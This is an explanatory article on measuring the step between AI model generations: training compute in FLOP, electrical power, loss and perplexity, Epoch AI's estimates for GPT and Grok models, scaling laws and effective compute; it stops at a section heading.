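# Can the gap between one chatbot generation and the next be stated as a multiple of compute or power?

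## What does it mean to call a new model "ten times" the old one?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting text one small piece at a time. Developers release new models every few months, but their public statements rarely make clear how big a step each one is. When Grok-3 launched in February 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it, said it had "more than 10 times" the compute power of its predecessor, according to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). His company described the same model as "the world's most intelligent", as Singh reported in *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it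 beat Anthropic*. Musk's number describes what went into Grok-3, not how much better the chatbot became, while OpenAI's two phrases describe the result without quantifying it.

"Ten times" could refer to at least six quantities: the arithmetic done in training, the electricity the computers draw, the model's prediction error, its percentage score on a test, its points on an index, or the length of the tasks it can finish. These quantities behave quite differently when someone divides the new model's value by the old one's.

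### How developers make a chatbot

In OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reduces making a model to three steps: building a large computer, using it to pretrain a model on a large body of data, and then drawing out the model's abilities by other means.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model starts as billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and feeds them through the model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model is called a base model. It can plausibly continue a contract or a piece of code, but it doesn't reliably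 answer people. Given a question, it may well write more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

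Many current models also do extra work before answering, by writing out a long series of intermediate steps called a "chain of thought". This doesn't change the parameters, and the developer pays for it again with every question.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives an unusually full breakdown of the training stages in GPU-hours (one processor chip running for an hour). Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, including about $10,000 for post-training.

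That split was soon out of date. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on the same base model, and the reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the combined total, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The textbook predicts that the share will keep rising, and estimates that a single research experiment in this area takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours as of 2026. Finding the right settings also takes compute, which the figure for one finished run leaves out. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly published model that cost about $2.75 million in total, describes nine days of post-training in which the team ran each stage several times.

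*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a developer pretrains once per model generation, whereas running the model is a continuing expense. Two models can also cost different amounts to run even when their answers are equally good. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that its model typically has to write more tokens than Google's Gemini-3.0-Pro to reach the same quality.

### Training compute and the rule of six

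GPU-hours depend on the chip, so researchers prefer to count the arithmetic itself. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. (Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed.) Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the usual shortcut in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

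C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. Working backwards from the error to find which way to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, or four more. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues judged this small for their models, but *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps a separate term for it.

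DeepSeek-V3 makes a good worked example, because its developer disclosed both numbers. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which means that each token passes through only a part of the network, about 37 billion parameters. For such models one counts only the active parameters, as *Hugging Carbon* (2026) does in estimating training emissions. With 14.8 trillion training tokens:

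6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ from its own formulas, which is close enough for comparisons in factors of ten. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is too high by a factor of eighteen.

The same arithmetic gives the compute needed for an answer. Running the model requires only the two forward operations, so DeepSeek-V3 uses roughly 74 billion FLOP per token. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 7.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and about four and a half billion such answers would use as much compute as the pretraining run.

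Parameter count is a poor proxy for compute. Apertus-70B, a Swiss open model, has about a tenth of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, but all of them are active, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists it with some 15 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice DeepSeek-V3's figure. Even within one family of models, "ten times bigger" is ambiguous. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) works out how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. By one of its methods, a model with 1 billion parameters should get 20 billion tokens, and a model with 10 billion parameters should get 219.5 billion. Making the model ten times larger by parameter count therefore takes about 110 times the compute.

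Training cost is no more reliable as a measure. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that training a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took around 430 times as many FLOP by the rule of six, but cost only about 200 times as much at the chip rental price DeepSeek assumed. The two cost estimates assume different chips at different hourly prices.

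### Loss and perplexity

Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text it did not train on. Suppose a test sentence begins "She put the kettle on the stove and". Based on the words before each token, an older model gives "stove" a probability of 1/16 and "and" a probability of 1/4. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the older model's losses are 2.77 and 1.39, an average of 2.08. A newer model gives each token a probability of 1/2, so its average loss is 0.69. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

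Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it gives the same information on another scale. The older model's perplexity is 8, meaning its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. The newer model's perplexity is 2. OpenAI also calls the loss "log-perplexity" because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

In this invented example, the loss fell to a third between the two models and the perplexity fell to a quarter. A press officer could truthfully announce either a threefold or a fourfold improvement from the same predictions.

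### Two meanings of "power"

In everyday speech, a "more powerful" model is one that does more or does it better. Power in this sense has no unit, so people who agree on the tasks can rank two models but can't calculate how many times more powerful one is than the other.

Electrical power is the rate at which a training cluster draws electricity, measured in megawatts. Energy is the total drawn over time, so a cluster that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 216,000 megawatt-hours. Power also differs from training compute. If the next cluster's chips do three times as many operations per unit of electricity, the cluster needs only about 3.3 times the megawatts to compute ten times as fast.

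Musk's "compute power" could mean either the total FLOP used to train Grok-3 or the speed of the cluster. The two give the same multiple only if the old and new models' training runs last equally long. For example, a cluster ten times as fast that runs for half the time delivers five times the compute.

### When a multiple makes sense

Twenty kilograms is twice ten kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds (44 to 22). The ratio between 20 and 10 degrees Celsius changes with the scale. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains with a similar pair of temperatures, the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention and does not mark an absence of heat. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from a true zero, the higher temperature is about 3.5% greater.

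The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the general rule: Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by what one can do to the numbers without losing information. If one may add a constant to every value, as when changing from one calendar to another, differences mean something and ratios do not. If one may only multiply, as when changing from inches to feet, ratios mean something too. So "ten times" requires a unit and a true zero. Applied to the six candidates, the test comes out like this:

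| Quantity | Unit | True zero? | Can it bear "ten times"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Electrical power | Megawatts | Yes | Yes |
| Loss | Average error per token | Yes, but real text never allows it | On paper; the ratio is hard to interpret |
| Percentage score | Share of questions right | Yes, and a ceiling at 100 | Only from 10% or below, and only for that test |
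| Index points | Points | No | No |
| Task length | Minutes or hours | Yes | Yes, of the length |

The loss row is hard to interpret because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. It lies somewhere above zero, since nobody can predict every next word of a text they have not seen. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own post acknowledges this limit. If the minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.9 to 0.75 would cover half of the remaining distance; if it were 0.3, the same fall would cover only a quarter. The measured loss also depends on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, an objection the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

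The index row refers to scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI fits to results from many tests and which has an arbitrary zero. Task lengths, by contrast, can be compared as multiples because, as Stevens noted, one period of time can be double another. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

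Version numbers fail the test entirely. They are close to Stevens's example of numerals that serve only as labels, the numbers given to football players. Developers choose them as product names, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5, on 14 April 2025 (*Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*). The steps between versions are also uneven. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Nor do the numbers rank models from different companies. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, noted in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was scoring a little below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

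### Performance and capability

A quantity can pass the test and still not measure what people are asking about. Most people who ask whether a chatbot is ten times its predecessor want to know what it can do for them, but FLOP and megawatts measure the compute and power the developer used.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, lay out the links in between. Money buys a number of operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware. Operations yield performance, at a rate that depends on the training methods. By performance they mean a hard metric, such as loss on a test set. Capabilities are the problems a model can solve in the real world, which are harder to quantify. Each link can stretch or shrink a multiple. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000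 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Measured by spending, the later classifier was less than a two-hundredth of the earlier one, and their performance was the same. (Some analysts fold the savings from better methods into an adjusted figure, "effective compute".)

The last link, from performance to capability, is the loosest. Pilz and colleagues hold that performance improves continuously while capabilities may appear abruptly. Benchmarks can measure either one. ImageNet tests the task its classifiers were trained for, whereas a law or science exam comes closer to measuring usefulness. Pachocki, who wants the industry to track loss, agrees that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who caution that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy.

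A chatbot can also become more capable without any improvement in its base model. Reasoning at the time of use makes a model better at hard problems without lowering its loss, a limitation that OpenAI's post also lists. For example, DeepSeek built R1 from its V3 base model with about 5% more GPU-hours, a multiple of about 1.05. According to the Irish Examiner, R1 matched or beat leading American models on a range of benchmarks.

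## How much more compute and electricity did each generation use?

Training compute rose by a factor of about 70 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. As far as outsiders can tell, no later step between OpenAI's numbered models has matched that increase, and training compute probably fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Outsiders have to estimate because OpenAI published the inputs for GPT-3 in 2020 but has not published them for its later flagship models. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, and they are much rougher than a number like "2.1 × 10²⁵" makes them look.

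### How outsiders estimate a training run

When a developer has disclosed a model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on, Epoch AI estimates the training compute by multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so there is little room to dispute the resulting estimate of about 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP).

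Without those two numbers, one can estimate compute from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives the formula as the number of chips times each chip's top speed, the length of the training run, and the utilisation, which is the share of the top speed that the chips reach. Chips often wait for data from memory or from one another, so utilisation in large runs is typically 30–50%.

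The two methods roughly agree for DeepSeek-V3. Its pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, on chips with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. At 30–50% utilisation that comes to between 2.9 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the rule of six gave 3.3 × 10²⁴. The agreement is a bit lucky, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in a coarser 8-bit format, in which the same chips run twice as fast. Starting from that speed would have doubled the estimate. Epoch AI describes a similar problem with a model called MedBERT, where missing details about the number format and the use of the chip's fast matrix units make the estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

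When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. Its final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated their compute the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

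Every entry in the database has a 90% interval, which is a factor of 3 either way for entries rated "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The documentation cites GPT-4 as a speculative entry because the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Taken literally, the interval means GPT-4 could have used anywhere from twice as much compute as GPT-3 to more than any training run Epoch AI knows of.

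That is probably too pessimistic. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, and it had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the earlier Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, as Epoch AI assumes, then GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection may have relied on the same secondhand reports for GPT-4's compute, so this is weaker support than it seems.

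A ratio of two estimates combines the errors in both. If each estimate can be off by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the ratio can be off by a factor of nearly 5.

### The estimates and their ratios

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-3 | 67 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ from test scores, or about 2.7 × 10²⁶ from its cluster | GPT-4 | 3 or 13 |
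| GPT-5 | No figure | GPT-4.5 | Probably below 1 |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Grok-2 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok-3 | 1.1 |

Musk's "more than 10 times" for Grok-3 is consistent with the estimated multiple of 15 but doesn't independently confirm it, because Epoch AI based its Grok figures on statements by xAI and Musk as well as training time and available hardware. The estimated multiple from Grok-3 to Grok 4 was much smaller, at 1.1, and the errors are large enough that the true value could easily be 1 or 2. Compute can hardly grow at all between whole version numbers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are indistinguishable in compute, at 3.6 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

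Training compute remains very uncertain even when a developer gives a hint about it. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic correcting the business professor Ethan Mollick by telling him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used that cost to estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

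GPT-4.5 has two figures because Epoch AI estimated its training compute in two ways. The lower figure comes from test scores. Later, while analysing OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It gave no FLOP total, but the middle of both ranges (about 63,000 chips and 122 days), at 40% utilisation, comes to roughly 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 13 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

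The cluster figure deserves more trust, because Epoch AI writes that it has better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training duration than about its FLOP. Estimating compute from test scores is also circular. If OpenAI used ten times the compute and got disappointing scores, an estimate based on those scores would be too low, and it would hide how little the extra compute had helped. For this reason, Epoch AI advises against using such estimates to study how scores depend on compute.

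### Ten times the compute, and a modest step

Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the GPT-4.5 team was "aiming for another 10x jump". No single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to spread the training over several.

The result underwhelmed people. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI itself judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and he calls that "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

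People may have expected too much from a tenfold increase in compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a line relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other. He or she then used the line to predict how a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would score. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line. But the Llama models came out so close together that better training methods had little time to contribute, whereas almost two years passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. A model with both ten times the compute and two years of better methods should score clearly above a line based on compute alone.

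OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining if OpenAI had kept to the old pattern of a roughly hundredfold increase per whole version number. It very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in where compute was most useful. Until about September 2024, developers typically put 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training. After the reinforcement-learning methods behind reasoning models arrived, tripling the small amount of post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the large amount of pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2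 million on post-training could get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the original total. The saving varies by benchmark, and Epoch AI had limited data to estimate it from.

Giving GPT-4.5 the same post-training could have produced an even better model, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and someone has to design the training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released that.

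Running costs may also have been a factor. Epoch AI is unsure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then made a cheaper copy. But Lockwood lists GPT-4.5 at $75 per million tokens read, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and a company seems unlikely to offer such an expensive model to all its users.

### Did GPT-6 reverse the fall?

Epoch AI thought that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good data or training tasks prevented it. One estimate it cites puts the growth of post-training compute at tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would match it within eight months. Tripling post-training would then take about as much compute as tripling everything. Epoch AI expected that developers would run out of gains that needed little compute and go back to larger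 training runs.

The little that OpenAI has disclosed suggests that the forecast was right. The company described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman wouldn't say whether Astra involved a new pretraining run or how big the model was, and gave the GPU count instead. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chips were of the Grace Blackwell generation. Each does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, against 10¹⁵ for an H100, so Astra's cluster was at least two and a half times as fast as the highest estimate of GPT-4.5's.

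Converting this to FLOP requires the length of the training run, which OpenAI hasn't given. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a duration of 90 to 120 days but names no source. Over that period, 100,000 chips at 30–50% utilisation would perform between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or two to five times the cluster-based figure for GPT-4.5. Infobae's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion adds no evidence, because it multiplies the same chip count and duration by a rental price.

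There is even less evidence about the training compute of other closed models of 2026. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has speculated, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that it trained Claude Mythos Preview with around 10²⁷ FLOP. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though Astra's was probably larger. Estimates are scarce partly because the test-score method fails for reasoning models, whose scores also depend on the computation they do when used. Epoch AI's list of large models therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's newer estimates, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cover the compute each developer uses for research and for serving customers. They can show that OpenAI as a whole has more compute than last year, but not how much of it went into Astra.

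### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

Electrical power has grown more slowly than compute because newer chips do more operations per unit of electricity. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the speed of the leading AI clusters grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year and their power by a factor of about 2.0. At those rates, speed grows about 6.3 times in two years and power about 4 times.

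The compute of the largest training runs has grown faster than cluster speed or power, by Epoch AI's estimate about fivefold a year since 2020, or 25 times in two years. Clusters became only 6.3 times as fast over two years, so the other factor of four must have come from longer runs, from giving one model a larger share of a cluster, or from joining clusters together, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Two years of progress at the frontier can therefore mean 25 times the training compute, 6 times the cluster speed or 4 times the power. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index shows a similar difference, with training compute doubling about every five months and the power for frontier training about once a year, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).

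xAI's two sites in Memphis make the differences concrete. Colossus had about 200,000 chips and drew about 300 MW in early 2025. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW in operation by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's ranking of data centres. The table compares three hypothetical runs at 40% utilisation, and assumes that xAI filled Colossus 2 entirely with Grace Blackwell racks.

| Run | Training compute | Power | Energy |
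|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, 90 days | 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 300 MW | 648,000 MWh |
| Colossus, 180 days | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 300 MW | 1,296,000 MWh |
| Colossus 2, 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 946 MW | 2,043,000 MWh |

Doubling the length of the run on Colossus doubles the compute and energy but doesn't change the power. Using Colossus 2 for the original 90 days multiplies the first run's power and energy by 3.2 and its compute by 5.6. Comparing the runs by power alone would therefore miss the difference between the first two and understate the increase in compute from the first to the third.

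Power estimates are also uncertain, partly because sources assume different overheads for cooling and other losses. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the power of each, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by an overhead of 1.08 for 2025. For 200,000 chips of 700 watts, this gives 275 MW, close to the 300 MW reported for Colossus. Infobae uses an overhead of 1.5. A rack of 72 Grace Blackwell chips draws about 140 kW, so Astra's 100,000 chips would need about 290 MW with Infobae's overhead and 210 MW with Epoch AI's.

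If we apply Epoch AI's overhead to both models and again take the middle of the estimated range, GPT-4.5's chips drew about 87 MW. On that estimate, Astra's cluster had about 2.4 times the power of GPT-4.5's and 4 times the speed.

Converting megawatts into compute is risky without knowing which chips a site uses. The largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 summary, built for Anthropic and Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of electrical power and compute equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s. It has 3.7 times the electrical power of Colossus and 3.5 times the compute, so the newer site provides no more compute per megawatt. Under the table's assumption, Colossus 2 would provide nearly twice as much per megawatt.

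Megawatts are a good check on reported hardware counts. PC Gamer's article has Huang talking about 100,000 server racks, but its headline says GPUs. At 140 kW each, that many racks would draw 14 GW, a dozen times the power available at New Carlisle. Huang expects the next training effort to use 400,000 GPUs, which Infobae calculates would draw 1.2 GW. That would mean four times Astra's compute only if the chips were the same and the run lasted as long, and he has given no duration.

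### What a count of the final run leaves out

The figures so far cover only each model's final training run and leave out the experiments that preceded it. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Its ranges for GPT-4.5's chips, training days and rental prices imply that the model's final run, the largest of the period, cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Epoch AI concluded that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The $5 billion is uncertain because the underlying documents included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some of the cost over.

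Counting experiments as well as the final training run can change which model used more compute. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total.

Training a model can also draw on compute used to train another model. A developer may have a large model write training text for a smaller one (synthetic data), or train the smaller one to reproduce the larger one's outputs (distillation). Suppose the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one 10²⁵. The small model's compute is either 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on whether the large model's training is included, and Epoch AI leaves open which is right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that no larger or more expensive model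 was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By contrast, Axios reports that OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models did a significant part of the supervision during training. A GPU count for Astra's own run may not include the compute used to train those other models.

Reinforcement learning compute is hard to count even when it is part of the model's own training. The rule of six covers only the prediction and the correction for each token. In reinforcement learning, the model must also write its attempts first, and the developer may discard many of them. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI could only assume that this stage took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Developers also use some compute for purposes other than making the model more capable. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but didn't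 say how much.

Training compute doesn't include the compute used to answer users. If two models have the same number of active parameters and nearly equal training compute, one that reasons for 10,000 tokens needs about twenty times as much compute per answer as one that replies in 500. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion running its models in 2024, more than the top of the cost range for GPT-4.5's final training run. That figure presumably excludes what Microsoft paid to run the same models in its own products.

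## Can better training methods be counted as extra compute?

Yes, researchers routinely do this. They estimate how much compute an older training method would have needed to match a newer model, then divide that by the compute the newer model used. The result is a multiple of compute, since both numbers are in FLOP. But it holds only for the older method, test and scale used, and changing any of these can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

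Nobody trains an enormous model the old way just to make the comparison, so the calculation needs a scaling law, a formula linking compute to results.

### From compute to loss and back

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team then trained according to its findings:

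L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. The fit supplies the other five values, E, A, B, α and β. E is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however good the model is. A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to the limited amount of training text. These two errors add up to the reducible loss.

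With the published values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the predicted loss for GPT-3 is 2.00. Its 175 billion parameters give a size error of 0.06 and its 300 billion tokens give a text error of 0.25, so having too little text raised its loss much more than having too few parameters.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a budget. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% less text. That lowers the size error by α percent and raises the text error by β percent. The best division is the point where the two changes cancel out:

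α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The ratio between the two errors therefore stays constant as the compute budget C grows. This requires N to grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and the reducible loss then falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published values of α and β, this last exponent is about −0.154, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

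One can also run the formula backwards, from loss to compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the inverted version:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

For GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.00, this gives 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. Dividing the same budget better would have lowered the loss as much as tripling it.

The power of 6.5 turns small errors in the fit into large errors in compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from the colours of a chart in the original paper. Its constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table shows what each fit implies.

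| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in reducible loss from ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |
| Compute needed to go from a loss of 2.1 to 2.0 | 6 times | 12 times |
| Saving from dividing GPT-3's budget better | 3.0 times | 1.6 times |

Halving the reducible loss takes less compute under the refit than under the published fit, but lowering the total loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes more. The refit has a higher irreducible loss, so that 0.1 drop removes 35% of its reducible loss, compared with 24% under the published fit.

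The refit is more believable. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. The Chinchilla paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the text error by about 13% for a typical dataset. Its fitting software also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. In addition, the published constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, the ratio the refit also implies.

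The refit is still imprecise, because its value for E has a standard error of 0.03. If E is higher or lower by that much and everything else is unchanged, reducing the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes between 9 and 17 times as much compute.

The constants can't be solved for exactly, so the standard procedure, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), searches from 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result. The Chinchilla formula itself may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with an alternative that usually has smaller errors. In one test of long-range extrapolation, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large as the alternative's (9.82 against 1.57).

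Loss depends on the test text and the tokens, so a loss that another developer measures on its own text can't simply go into the formula. OpenAI used its own text for the figures it published in November 2026.

### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

One common way to measure improvement in training methods is to pick an old result and see how much less compute is now needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, newer methods could reach AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, so the compute needed had halved every 16 months.

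In 2012 terms, then, each FLOP in 2019 was worth 44. This is the idea behind effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × the saving from better methods

If a developer uses ten times the compute of its last model, and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute has risen thirtyfold. The efficiency gain depends partly on how well people used the old method. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if AlexNet's creators had stopped training after 62 passes through the data, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

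The other way is to start from the improved model and ask what it would have cost to do as well without the improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the answer the compute-equivalent gain. In principle one measures it like this:

1. Train a model with compute C and without the improvement, dividing the budget optimally, and measure its performance.
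2. Train a model with the same compute and with the improvement, and measure its performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and many of their gains are lower bounds calculated from other people's results. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. So the gain on those tests was more than 20, from extra training that used about 0.1% of the original compute.

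The gain can differ greatly from one test to another. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions. Its gain was more than 130 on some other language tests, but many showed no gain. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything.

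### How fast do methods improve?

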